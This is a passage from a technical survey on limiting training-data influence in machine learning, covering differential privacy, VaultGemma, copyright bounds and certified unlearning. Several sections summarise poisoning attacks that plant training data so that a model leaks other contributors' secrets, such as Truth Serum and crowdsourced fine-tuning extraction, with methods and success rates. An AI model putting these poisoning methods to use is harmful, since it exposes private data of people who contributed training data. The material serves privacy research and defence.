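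A filter could also estimate how much each training example contributes to the trait, regardless of the example's content. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this in September on three open-weight models. On one of them, removing the highest-scoring examples worked well against a preference for dogs but much less well against a preference for elephants, and the researchers could not explain the difference. It was usually more effective to mask the numbers on which teachers with different preferences would disagree. This method requires building the other teachers, and a developer who does not know which trait to look for may not know which ones to build.

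### Attackers who steer the release

A release rule that is reasonable for users who only watch can still fail against users who can change its inputs. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed for conventional programs, requires that if a passive attacker cannot distinguish two secrets, an active attacker cannot either. Sabelfeld and Sands classify it as a rule about who controls the release, because it accepts any leak that the attacker cannot influence.

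In the one-weight model, suppose the developer releases w rounded to the nearest ten. With A's values at 2 and 4 and C's at 12, the public sees 10 for any b above 2 and below 42, so nobody can tell whether B supplied 6 or 9. Now suppose C is the attacker and knows A's values. C supplies 6 instead of 12:

| B supplies | Released if C supplies 12 | Released if C supplies 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 (w = 6) | 0 (w = 4.5) |
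| 9 | 10 (w = 6.75) | 10 (w = 5.25) |

C's false value moves w close to the point where rounding changes the output, so the release now reveals which number B supplied. The rounding rule is therefore not robust.

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed that poisoned training data can do the same to neural networks. They begin with a classifier that gives an image the majority label among its three nearest neighbours in the training set. An attacker wants to learn, by querying the classifier once with a picture of a dog, whether that picture is in the set. The attacker plants two copies of the picture, one labelled "dog" and one "truck", and a slightly altered copy labelled "truck". If the original is present, the three nearest neighbours are the three exact copies, and the classifier returns "dog" by two votes to one. If it is absent, the altered copy is the third neighbour,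 and the classifier returns "truck".

Mislabelled copies of an image also make a neural network's behaviour depend more heavily on whether the original is in the training set, although the network does not count votes like this. Correctly labelled copies would not help the attacker, because the model would then memorise the image whether or not the original was present. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, the attack identified 59% of the training images with eight planted images, up from 7% without them, with false alarms for 0.1% of the images not in the set. In another test, finding a secret six-digit number in a language model's training text took a median of 230 guesses with 64 planted sentences, down from 9,018 without them.

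The yes-or-no definition of robust declassification does not capture this well. Someone who can see the exact weights might in principle distinguish almost any two training sets without poisoning anything, so under the definition an active attacker would have nothing to gain. Poisoning makes the secrets easier to find, so a useful version for trained models would have to limit how much more an active attacker can learn. Releasing a jointly trained model fails that standard whenever users can contribute training data.

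Several firms can use cryptography to train a model together without showing each other their data, but each firm chooses what to contribute. A firm can therefore follow the protocol exactly and still poison the model to expose the others' data.

Two 2026 papers extend the result to language models. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who knows the format of a record, such as a form with an identity number, but not the number itself. The attacker plants similar records with wrong numbers, each preceded by a few words chosen so that training makes the wrong numbers less likely. The real number then stands out from its neighbours, and the model memorises it. Using planted data alone, the attack extracted up to 86% of the secrets.

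In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) study companies that fine-tune models on questions submitted by users. Their attacker submits ordinary questions and answers, along with exchanges in which someone asks for a question on a topic and receives one of the attacker's own questions. The model learns to recite training questions on request, including those from other users. With Qwen2.5-14B, the attacker could recover 2.38% of other users' questions almost word for word without these exchanges, and 8.84% after adding 50 of them to 5,040 honest examples. The attacker needed only the model's text outputs. In a test with 100 planted examples, the best of four filters caught 39% of them, and most of the examples it flagged were honest.

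An attacker can also lose the advantage if the training set contains correctly labelled near-copies of the target record. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reproduces the attack from *Truth Serum* and finds that adding these copies makes the target harder to identify than it was before the poisoning. This protects only records for which someone has added such copies.

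A system that satisfies noninterference does not have this weakness, because an attacker who plants documents in one expert's domain still learns nothing about domains outside their access policy. Joint training needs a release rule that holds even for poisoned datasets. Tramèr and colleagues point out that differential privacy provides one, and Wutschitz and colleagues treat differentially private training as a declassification once the operator has accepted its limit on leakage. Al Mamun and colleagues found that this training stopped their poisoned models from printing the secrets. However, they could still recover secrets by comparing the model's losses on different candidates, unless the training added so much noise that the model became much less useful.

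## Differential privacy as a bound on influence

Differential privacy lets every part of the training data influence a model but limits how much. The limit holds for every possible dataset, including a poisoned one. Developers enforce the limit by adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model worse.

### The definition

Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one unit of data, such as one record or everything from one user. A randomised procedure f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

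Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For a neural network, the output of f is usually the full set of trained weights. If δ is 0, changing one unit can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 22,000 for ε = 10. The slack δ is normally tiny and allows for rare outcomes that exceed the limit. Wutschitz and colleagues write that in theory only values of ε up to 1 could count as meaningful protection, although values up to 10 have weakened real attacks.

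The guarantee also covers anything later computed from the weights. An attack on a published model is one such computation, so it cannot distinguish D from D′ any better than is possible from the weights.

### Adding noise to the one-weight model

Suppose the developer of the one-weight model limits values to the range 0 to 12, counting anything larger as 12, and treats the number of records as public. Replacing one of the four records then changes the mean by at most 12 / 4 = 3.

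The developer publishes w plus noise from a Laplace distribution, instead of w = 6 itself. The density of the noise at a distance t from the distribution's centre is proportional to e^(−t/s), where s is the distribution's scale. Moving the centre by 3 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(3/s). With s = 3/ε, this factor is e^ε, so publishing the noisy number satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

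At ε = 1, the published number differs from the true mean by more than 3 about 37% of the time. A user who knows the other values can still estimate B's value as 4w − 18, which gave the exact answer before noise was added. But multiplying by 4 also multiplies the noise, raising its scale to 12, the width of the whole permitted range.

A larger dataset makes the average useful again. With a million records, replacing one record moves the mean by at most 0.000012, so noise of that scale is enough at ε = 1. The published mean is then almost exact, but any estimate of B's value is as uncertain as before.

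Owner A has two records. Replacing both can move the mean by 6, which changes probabilities by a factor of up to e^(2ε) when the noise has scale 3/ε. A's guarantee is therefore only 2ε, and the developer would have to double the noise scale to give every owner a guarantee of ε.

### How it relates to noninterference

If ε and δ are both 0, the definition requires neighbouring datasets to give identical output distributions. Any dataset can become any other through a series of single changes, so the output cannot depend on the data. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, observe that differential privacy with ε = 0 is identical to noninterference. Achieving this in the one-weight model would require infinitely wide noise.

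For this equivalence, Wutschitz and colleagues assume that users may read the data they contribute. Differential privacy assigns each item to one contributor, typically its author, whereas a security label lists everyone who may read the item. If a contractor writes a report and then loses access to it, the report is still the contractor's data under differential privacy, but noninterference requires the system to keep its contents from the contractor.

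For larger values of ε, Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, show that a function is ε-differentially private exactly when it satisfies "ε-noninterference" for each record taken separately. Tiwari and colleagues use the same name for a condition on whole security domains. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that agree on every domain in a user's access policy. For every query and every set O of answers, ε-noninterference requires

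e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[answer from D is in O] / Pr[answer from D′ is in O] ≤ e^ε

All the forbidden domains can change at once, and the permitted ones can influence the answer without limit. In the one-weight model, an answer to a user cleared for A and C needs noise of scale 3/ε, because only B's record is forbidden. The scale rises to 6/ε for a user cleared only for A, because B's and C's records can change together, and to 9/ε for a user cleared only for B.

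This bound applies to one answer at a time. If a user collects 100 independently sampled answers, the combined factor can reach e^(100ε), so a real system would also have to limit the number of queries or choose a very small ε. Tiwari and colleagues left the design of such a system to future work.

### Private gradient descent

The developer of the one-weight model could calculate the noise because no value could exceed 12. A document has no such natural limit on how far it can move a network's weights. The standard training method, DP-SGD, imposes a limit at every step:

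1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each example.
2. Measure the length of each gradient across all the weights, and shrink any gradient longer than a chosen limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to the total for each weight. The standard deviation of the noise is σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.
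5. Calculate the total privacy loss over all the steps.

In the earlier batch of three documents, the gradients for one weight were 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. If we treat that weight as the whole network and set C = 0.3, clipping gives 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5. If the third gradient were 0.6 instead, clipping would reduce it to 0.3, so the total would stay at 0.5. A different replacement could change the total, but by no more than 0.6, and the noise partly hides that change.

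The simplest method adds up the ε values of all the steps, but 100,000 steps at 0.01 each would then give a total of 1,000. More careful methods give much smaller totals. They account for the random choice of batches, so any particular example is absent from most steps and an observer doesn't know which. They also account for the noise, which makes it unlikely that every step reveals a lot.

### Records, users and domains

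The value of ε means little without the unit it protects. If replacing one record changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, then replacing k records changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). A group of k records therefore has a guarantee of kε.

This guarantee is usually far too weak for a whole security domain. The domains that Tiwari and colleagues built from Reddit forums contain between 3,000 and 900,000 samples each. If each sample is protected at ε = 8, a moderate setting in work on language models, a domain of 3,000 samples is protected only at ε = 24,000. The corresponding factor, e^24,000, has more than 10,000 digits, so the guarantee rules out nothing in practice. To protect that domain at ε = 1, the developer would have to protect each sample at ε = 1/3,000.

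The noise needed to protect a domain depends on its share of the data. Suppose a training set has 16,000 values between 0 and 12, and one domain supplies 4,000 of them. Replacing those 4,000 values can move the mean by up to 3, so protecting the domain takes noise of scale 3/ε. More data does not reduce the noise needed if the domain grows in proportion. If no domain holds more than 0.1% of the data, a scale of 0.012/ε is enough.

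User-level differential privacy therefore suits services with millions of users, and Tiwari and colleagues also recommend it for such services over training an expert for each person. A law firm with five large clients would do better with a separate expert for each client.

Documents with several authors don't fit either arrangement well. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that people who work together produce related data, and that a developer may not know which groups exist. They also note that once training has used up the privacy budget, the total ε an operator will accept, the developer cannot train on the same data again to reflect a change in permissions.

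### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. It was then the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Training took 100,000 steps, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences, or roughly 530 million tokens. That is more than a hundred times the batch size of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The noise doesn't grow with the number of examples, so a larger batch dilutes it. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend training a much smaller model on much larger batches than a developer would choose without differential privacy.

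The model is much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and closer to the much older GPT-2. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design. Google trained VaultGemma on the same data mixture as the older Gemma 2.

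To test for memorisation, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some samples.

The formal guarantee is narrower than this result might suggest. Long documents fill several sequences, and the training mixture can include one document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. For k sequences, the slack grows to

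δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With VaultGemma's published numbers, the slack exceeds 1 once k reaches 13, so from there on the bound allows any change in probability. An article of about 1,500 words that fills two sequences and appears seven times makes k equal to 14. A calculation based directly on the training noise could give a tighter bound for groups, but the technical report includes only the guarantee for a single sequence.

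The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, which Google reused from its earlier models and built without differential privacy. The stated ε therefore does not limit leaks through the vocabulary, such as those Debenedetti and colleagues described.

### Private models and facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private models get more facts wrong. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from the titles, split the results into claims, and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2, whose training data predates the articles, scored 39.1%. VaultGemma probably trained on these articles but gained little or nothing from them on this measure. Human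 judges often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims, but in a separate comparison they also found more errors from a private model.

The same researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε of 13 or less the model learned none of them. These numbers do not transfer directly to large models, since the experiment used only a small set of invented facts. VaultGemma, which trained with huge batches that dilute the noise, answers some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2.

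Google's later publications discuss private fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library Google used to train VaultGemma, reports that Google has also privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters internally. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) presents a method for fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data.

Private fine-tuning is less demanding than private pretraining, but its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data and does not limit the influence of any pretraining source. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can give a false sense of security, because the base model may have memorised personal information during ordinary pretraining.

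### Influence without names

Suppose a newspaper asks whether its articles affected a particular answer. If the developer protected each publisher's whole archive at ε = 0.1, it can reply that the archive changed the answer's probability by at most about 10%, apart from the small slack δ. This bound holds for every publisher and every answer, so the developer doesn't need to examine the answer or trace the archive's influence through the weights.

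Differential privacy is useful for showing that no single source had much influence on a model. It can also limit poisoning if the guarantee is strong enough for the number of documents an attacker might plant. Ensuring that 250 documents change the probability of a harmful behaviour by no more than a factor of 2 requires a per-document ε of about 0.003.

Differential privacy doesn't identify the sources behind an answer. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) cites a definition by Livni and colleagues of when an algorithm must credit one of its inputs. Under that definition, a differentially private algorithm never has to credit any of them. Such a guarantee wouldn't help a newspaper that wants payment in proportion to its contribution.

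Many records can together determine a model's output even when each has only a small influence. If a medical model trained with differential privacy recommends a dangerous dose, an investigator can conclude that no single record was likely to be responsible, but cannot identify which thousand records together caused the recommendation. A large ε is even less informative, because it is only an upper limit on influence and does not show that any source had an effect.

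### Facts that appear in many people's data

Some researchers argue that differential privacy implicitly assumes that people's records are unrelated. Tschantz, Sen and Datta illustrate the objection with a survey about a genetic disease in which Ada and her son Byron both take part. Byron inherited some of his genes from Ada, so his answer also reveals something about her. An observer of the result could therefore learn more about Ada than one would expect from the ε for one record.

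Tschantz and colleagues reply that differential privacy limits the effect of a record, not what someone can infer from related records. If Ada's entry changes while Byron's stays the same, the probability of any result changes by at most a factor of e^ε, whether or not they are related. If Ada's genes had been different, Byron's might have been too, and the effect through both records could reach a factor of e^(2ε). Tschantz and colleagues connect this to Frank McSherry's distinction between "secrets about you" and "secrets from you". Differential privacy protects the second kind, the data a person hands over.

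The reply succeeds for questions of influence because it shows that the bound on each contribution needs no assumption about the others. It is less useful to an organisation whose secret appears in many people's data. Suppose 200 employees mention a planned merger in their emails, and the developer protects each employee's data at ε = 0.05. The guarantee for the merger is then only ε = 200 × 0.05 = 10, so a model could reveal the merger without violating the guarantee for any employee. Sinha and McKenna state the same limit for VaultGemma, which can generally reproduce a fact that appears in many training sequences.

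Noninterference could keep the merger secret if the firm put all the emails in one restricted domain, but the firm would have to know everywhere the secret appears.

### Comparing a model with one that lacks the work

Copyright raises a narrower question, because the law protects an author's expression and leaves the ideas free for others to use. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a bound for this purpose, called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work c, they take a "safe" model that trained without access to c. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every such work,

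p(y given x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y given x)

If the safe model would produce something very similar to c with probability 10⁻³⁰, then with k = 20 the real model would do so with probability at most about 10⁻²⁴.

This definition resembles differential privacy but limits only the model's outputs. A model whose weights contained the entire training set could satisfy it if the model never output the works. The definition also compares the real training set only with versions that lack one work, whereas noninterference considers every possible replacement.

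One way to build such a model needs no added noise. The developer splits the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and trains a model on each. The final model takes the lower of their two probabilities for each output, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each model has memorised one work, prints it half the time, and otherwise behaves exactly like the other model:

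| Output | First model | Second model | Lower probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model prints neither work, and no output is more than twice as likely as it is under either of the two models, so k = 1. Computing the lower probability for every possible text is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues also describe a version that samples from an ordinary model and rejects any output whose probability exceeds its probability under one of the safe models by too large a factor.

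Cohen shows that near access-freeness can still allow verbatim copying, because the bound covers one prompt at a time. For example, suppose the safe models answer every prompt with 0 or 1 at random, and another model answers prompt i with the i-th bit of the training data. That model gives each answer with probability 1, while the safe models give it with probability one half, so the model satisfies the definition with k = 1. A user who asks for every bit in turn recovers the whole dataset. Cohen proves that this can happen however small k is, although a smaller k requires more queries.

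Another weakness of splitting the data is that the value of k varies with the prompt. Cohen constructs a training algorithm for which a description of a book's ideas, containing none of its protected wording, makes the combined model output the book. The models trained on the two halves disagree completely on that prompt, so the bound is meaningless there.

Cohen's alternative is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. It covers a user's whole interaction with a model, including repeated prompts. Suppose a user would copy a protected work with probability at most β when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. The training method provides clean-room protection if the user's probability of copying any protected work with the real model is at most some small κ.

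Differentially private training meets this standard under certain conditions, with a risk of about

κ ≈ e^ε × β × N

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the training data gives access to. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β of around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the second value gives a risk of about 3%, but the first gives a bound of about 30, which says nothing about a probability. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

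The training set must also be "golden", meaning that at most one item in it is, or derives from, any given copyrighted work. If a newspaper article also appears on a blog, the developer has to find and remove one of the copies. Cohen accepts that this is unrealistic for large models' pretraining data, but suggests that it may be practical in some smaller settings.

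## Certified unlearning: matching a model that never saw the data

Near access-freeness and clean-room protection compare a model with one trained without a particular work, and developers must arrange for them before or during training. Machine unlearning begins after a model has been trained, when an owner withdraws some data. The developer then tries to produce a model that could have come from training without that data, preferably with less computation than retraining.

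### Exact and certified unlearning

Let D be the training set and F the part that an owner wants removed. A training procedure A turns D into a model. An unlearning procedure U takes that model, D and F, and returns a new model. Exact unlearning requires that, for every D and F,

U(A(D), D, F) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) compares distributions because training is random. Two runs on the same data can end with different weights, so a difference in weights does not show that any of F remains. Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition, and so does deleting an expert that nothing else in the system depended on.

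Certified unlearning allows a small difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set S of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] / Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

A looser version adds a slack δ, as in differential privacy. A model trained with differential privacy already meets this standard for one record, but a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily private. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training examples and looks up the most similar ones, so deleting an example from the store is exact unlearning, although the classifier isn't private at all.

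Some later work changes what the unlearned model has to resemble. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) allows any reference procedure that never receives F, and mostly uses its own unlearning procedure applied to a retrained model. This definition does not guarantee the model's quality, since a procedure that set every weight to zero would satisfy it with ε = 0.

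Both definitions are weaker than noninterference. They cover one named set of data, compare its presence only with its absence, and apply only after it is removed. In the one-weight model, removing B's value of 6 leaves w at 6, so the original model already counts as exactly unlearned for B, even though B interferes under the stricter definition.

Unlearning also cannot undo what the old model has already revealed. When C withdraws its 12, w should fall from 6 to 4. Although the new model contains no trace of C's value, anyone who saved both numbers and knows that one of four values was removed can recover it exactly by calculating 4 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 12.

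### Sharded retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues make retraining cheaper by limiting in advance how far each example's influence can spread. Their method, SISA, works as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into separate shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of gradients between them.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the weights before each new slice.
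4. Answer queries by combining the models' outputs, for example by majority vote.
5. When an owner withdraws an example, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

The researchers used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, removing 8 examples was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch, and on images of house numbers, removing 18 was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, removing 39 examples was 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that drop to about two points.

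The savings shrink quickly as requests increase, because random requests land in different shards. Eight requests handled together hit about 7 of the 20 shards on average, and 39 requests hit about 17. A publisher with a thousand articles would almost certainly have some in every shard, so removing them all would require retraining every model. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that owners are likely to withdraw, which brings the design closer to one expert per owner. But SISA consults every model for every query, so it doesn't control who can benefit from which data.

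### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating where the remaining data would have put the weights. They use Newton's method, which estimates the lowest point of a curve from its slope and curvature at the current position:

new w = w − slope / curvature

After C leaves the one-weight model, the loss on the remaining data is

L(w) = ((w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + (w − 6)²) / 3

At w = 6 the slope is 2 × (4 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 4, and the curvature is 2 everywhere. One step gives 6 − 4/2 = 4, which is exactly the mean of 2, 4 and 6. A single step is enough because the loss is quadratic, so its slope changes at a constant rate. With many weights, a matrix of curvatures called the Hessian replaces the one curvature value. Guo and colleagues show that one step is still enough for least-squares regression, so removal is exact and needs no noise.

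For other losses, the curvature changes between the old minimum and the new one, so a single Newton step doesn't land on the new minimum. Suppose the one-weight model had minimised the average fourth power of the distances instead of the square. Training on all four values would give w ≈ 6.84, and training without C's would give 4. One Newton step from 6.84 reaches only 5.43, and a second reaches 4.41. If C had supplied 20 instead of 12, the first step would have ended at about 7.95, so the remaining error still depends on C's value.

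Guo and colleagues measure the leftover by the slope that remains after the step, which would be zero at the true optimum. They prove that its size is at most

4γG² / (λ²(n − 1))

Here n is the number of examples, G is the largest gradient from one example, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and γ limits how fast the curvature can change. For squared error, γ is 0, so no error remains. More steps also reduce the error. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that as the number of weights p grows with the data, the error shrinks like p^(−0.5) after one step and p^(−1.5) after two.

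Even a small error left after unlearning can reveal that a model was trained on a record. A weight might be exactly 0 in a model that never saw the record and 0.001 in a model that saw it and then unlearned it. To hide the difference, Guo and colleagues add a random tilt b × w to the loss during the original training, where w is the weight. If the loss with tilt b still has slope u at the unlearned weight, that weight is the exact optimum for the tilt b − u. When b is drawn from a distribution wide enough that b − u is nearly as likely as b, an observer can't reliably tell whether the model unlearned the record or never saw it.

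The traces of deleted data left by successive removals add up, so the developer keeps a running total of the bound on them and retrains when it passes a limit. In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a frozen public network. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, they could make more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

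The proof requires a convex loss, which has a single valley. A deep network's loss has many, and removing data could make training settle in a different one.

### Adding noise to deep networks

One response is to adapt the Newton step. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a version by Zhang and colleagues that adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, so that the step still makes sense where the loss curves downward. This damping makes the step fall short even in the simple case. With a constant of 2, the weight in the one-weight model moves from 6 to 5 instead of to 4. Koloskova and colleagues object that the certificate also requires a smooth loss and knowledge of the smallest curvature at a unique best model, which rules out most practical networks.

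Their own method makes no assumptions about the loss. It treats the trained model as something to blur and then repair:

1. Shrink the full set of weights to a maximum length R.
2. Compute a gradient on the retained data only, clip it to length G, take a step, and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
3. Repeat for T steps, then fine-tune on the retained data as usual, without clipping or noise.

To see why this works, imagine a second run of the same procedure that starts from a model trained without F. After the first step, the two models are at most 2R apart, however different they were before. Both runs then use the same retained data, and clipping limits how much farther each step can push them apart. Without a penalty on large weights, it is enough for the noise at each step to have variance

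σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (R + ηGT)² / (ε²T)

where η is the learning rate. With enough noise, an observer can't reliably tell which starting point produced the result. The final fine-tuning uses only retained data, so it can't bring F back.

Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their networks were tiny, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. These are the passes through the CIFAR-10 data needed to reach a given accuracy:

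| Target accuracy | Retraining from scratch | Unlearning with clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

Unlearning saves a third of the passes at the 30% target, 44% at the 40% target and 23% at the 50% target. In a larger test, the researchers froze a public image network and certified removal only from three new layers on top. Unlearning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training strong enough to cover the whole forgotten set never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with the much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

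The main obstacle is model size. If every weight receives noise of standard deviation σ, the noise across d weights has a length of about σ√d, which is 141σ for 20,000 weights and about 84,000σ for 7 billion. The clipped gradient stays the same length. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the method to a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of further fine-tuning did not restore it.

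They also explain why unlearning with this kind of guarantee is hard to make both useful and fast. The proof covers every possible starting model, including one with random weights. If a fixed number of noisy steps reliably turned the trained model into a good one, the same steps would have to turn a random model into a good one too, since the results must be nearly indistinguishable. The developer would then have a faster way to train from scratch.

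Dolgova and Stich therefore make two changes. They add noise to one block of weights at a time, and they replace the worst-case distance 2R with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models really are. When they removed one class of images from CIFAR-10, the unlearned model scored 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and unlearning took 51 seconds instead of 46 minutes. But the certificate holds only if the true distance is no larger than the estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs, with data removed from one run in each pair. This calibration takes far more compute than a single retraining, so the method saves compute overall only if the developer can reuse the calibration for many similar requests.

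Other recent proofs rely on stronger assumptions. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the retrained model to be far from the original but needs a uniformly convex penalty on the weights. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) sets the noise according to the example being removed, since typical examples need less than unusual ones, but leaves deep networks an open problem. Worst-case proofs may also require more noise than necessary. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), tests of a method developed by Koloskova and colleagues detected almost no trace of the removed data even when the certificate allowed ε = 100,000, though a better test might find more.

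### Requests that react to the model

Many unlearning proofs assume that people decide what to withdraw without looking at the model. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out that people may withdraw their data because of what a model reveals about them, and show that SISA's exact guarantee can then fail.

In their example, every training example appears twice and SISA divides the data at random among three shards. Each model memorises its own shard, and the system answers by majority vote. It gets an example right if the two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. If someone then requests the deletion of every example the system gets right, the only pairs left are those with both copies in the same shard. Only one of the three models has memorised each pair, so the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch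 would divide the data again and get about two thirds of them right. SISA has retrained everything it was supposed to, but because it keeps the old division, it gives a result that fresh training would almost never produce.

Procedures that are deterministic, or that draw all their randomness after the request, avoid this problem. Gupta and colleagues include Guo and colleagues' method in this group, but it doesn't clearly fit because it draws its random tilt before training. For SISA, they propose adding noise to the published predictions so that users can't learn which shard holds which example. They admit that the resulting guarantee is too weak for most realistic settings. In experiments on images, much less noise than the theory requires stopped their attack.

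Even full retraining can preserve the influence of an owner who withdrew, if their data affected who else withdrew. Suppose owner A withdraws whenever the published weight w is above 5. With C's 12 in the data, w is 6, so A leaves. C then leaves too, and the developer retrains on B's 6 alone, which gives w = 6. If C had never taken part, w would have been 4, so A would have stayed and w would not have changed. C's value determined whether A's data remained, and retraining on the remaining data cannot remove this implicit flow.

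People may also coordinate their deletion requests. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a guild of romance authors who vote to withdraw all their books together. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, deletions chosen by estimating how much each example contributed to accuracy did clearly more damage than random ones. A perfect unlearning method would not prevent this, because a model retrained without the most useful data is also worse.

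### Students and synthetic data

By the time an owner withdraws, other people may have trained models on the original model's outputs. If someone copied w = 6 into a student before C left, correcting the original to 4 leaves the student at 6. Correcting a model also doesn't change the synthetic text it wrote before the removal. Filtering that text for the owner's material is not enough, because the experiments on subliminal learning showed that harmless-looking outputs can carry a teacher's traits.

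A developer who controls both models can plan for this. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) extends SISA to a teacher and a student, each made of several separately trained parts. Each part of the student learns from its own group of teacher parts, which join one at a time. When someone withdraws an example from the teacher's data, the developer retrains the teacher part that learned from it and replaces every label that part helped to produce. The developer then retrains only the affected part of the student, starting from the weights saved before that teacher part joined. The method requires these saved weights and a record of which teacher part produced which label, and an outside company that trained on a public chatbot's answers would normally have neither.

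### What removal leaves behind

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers and researchers expect too much even from perfect unlearning. The paper distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which stops a model from producing particular outputs, and neither guarantees the other.

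A model can generate a phone number after retraining without it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It can also infer a person's health from a few details in the prompt and the records of similar people. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse because its training data includes people's own photographs of him. Removing more data would eventually prevent this, but a developer who removed every cartoon mouse would also lose many images that nobody had asked to withdraw.

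In the one-weight model, the removal of B's value is exact, yet the model still outputs 6, the very number that B withdrew.

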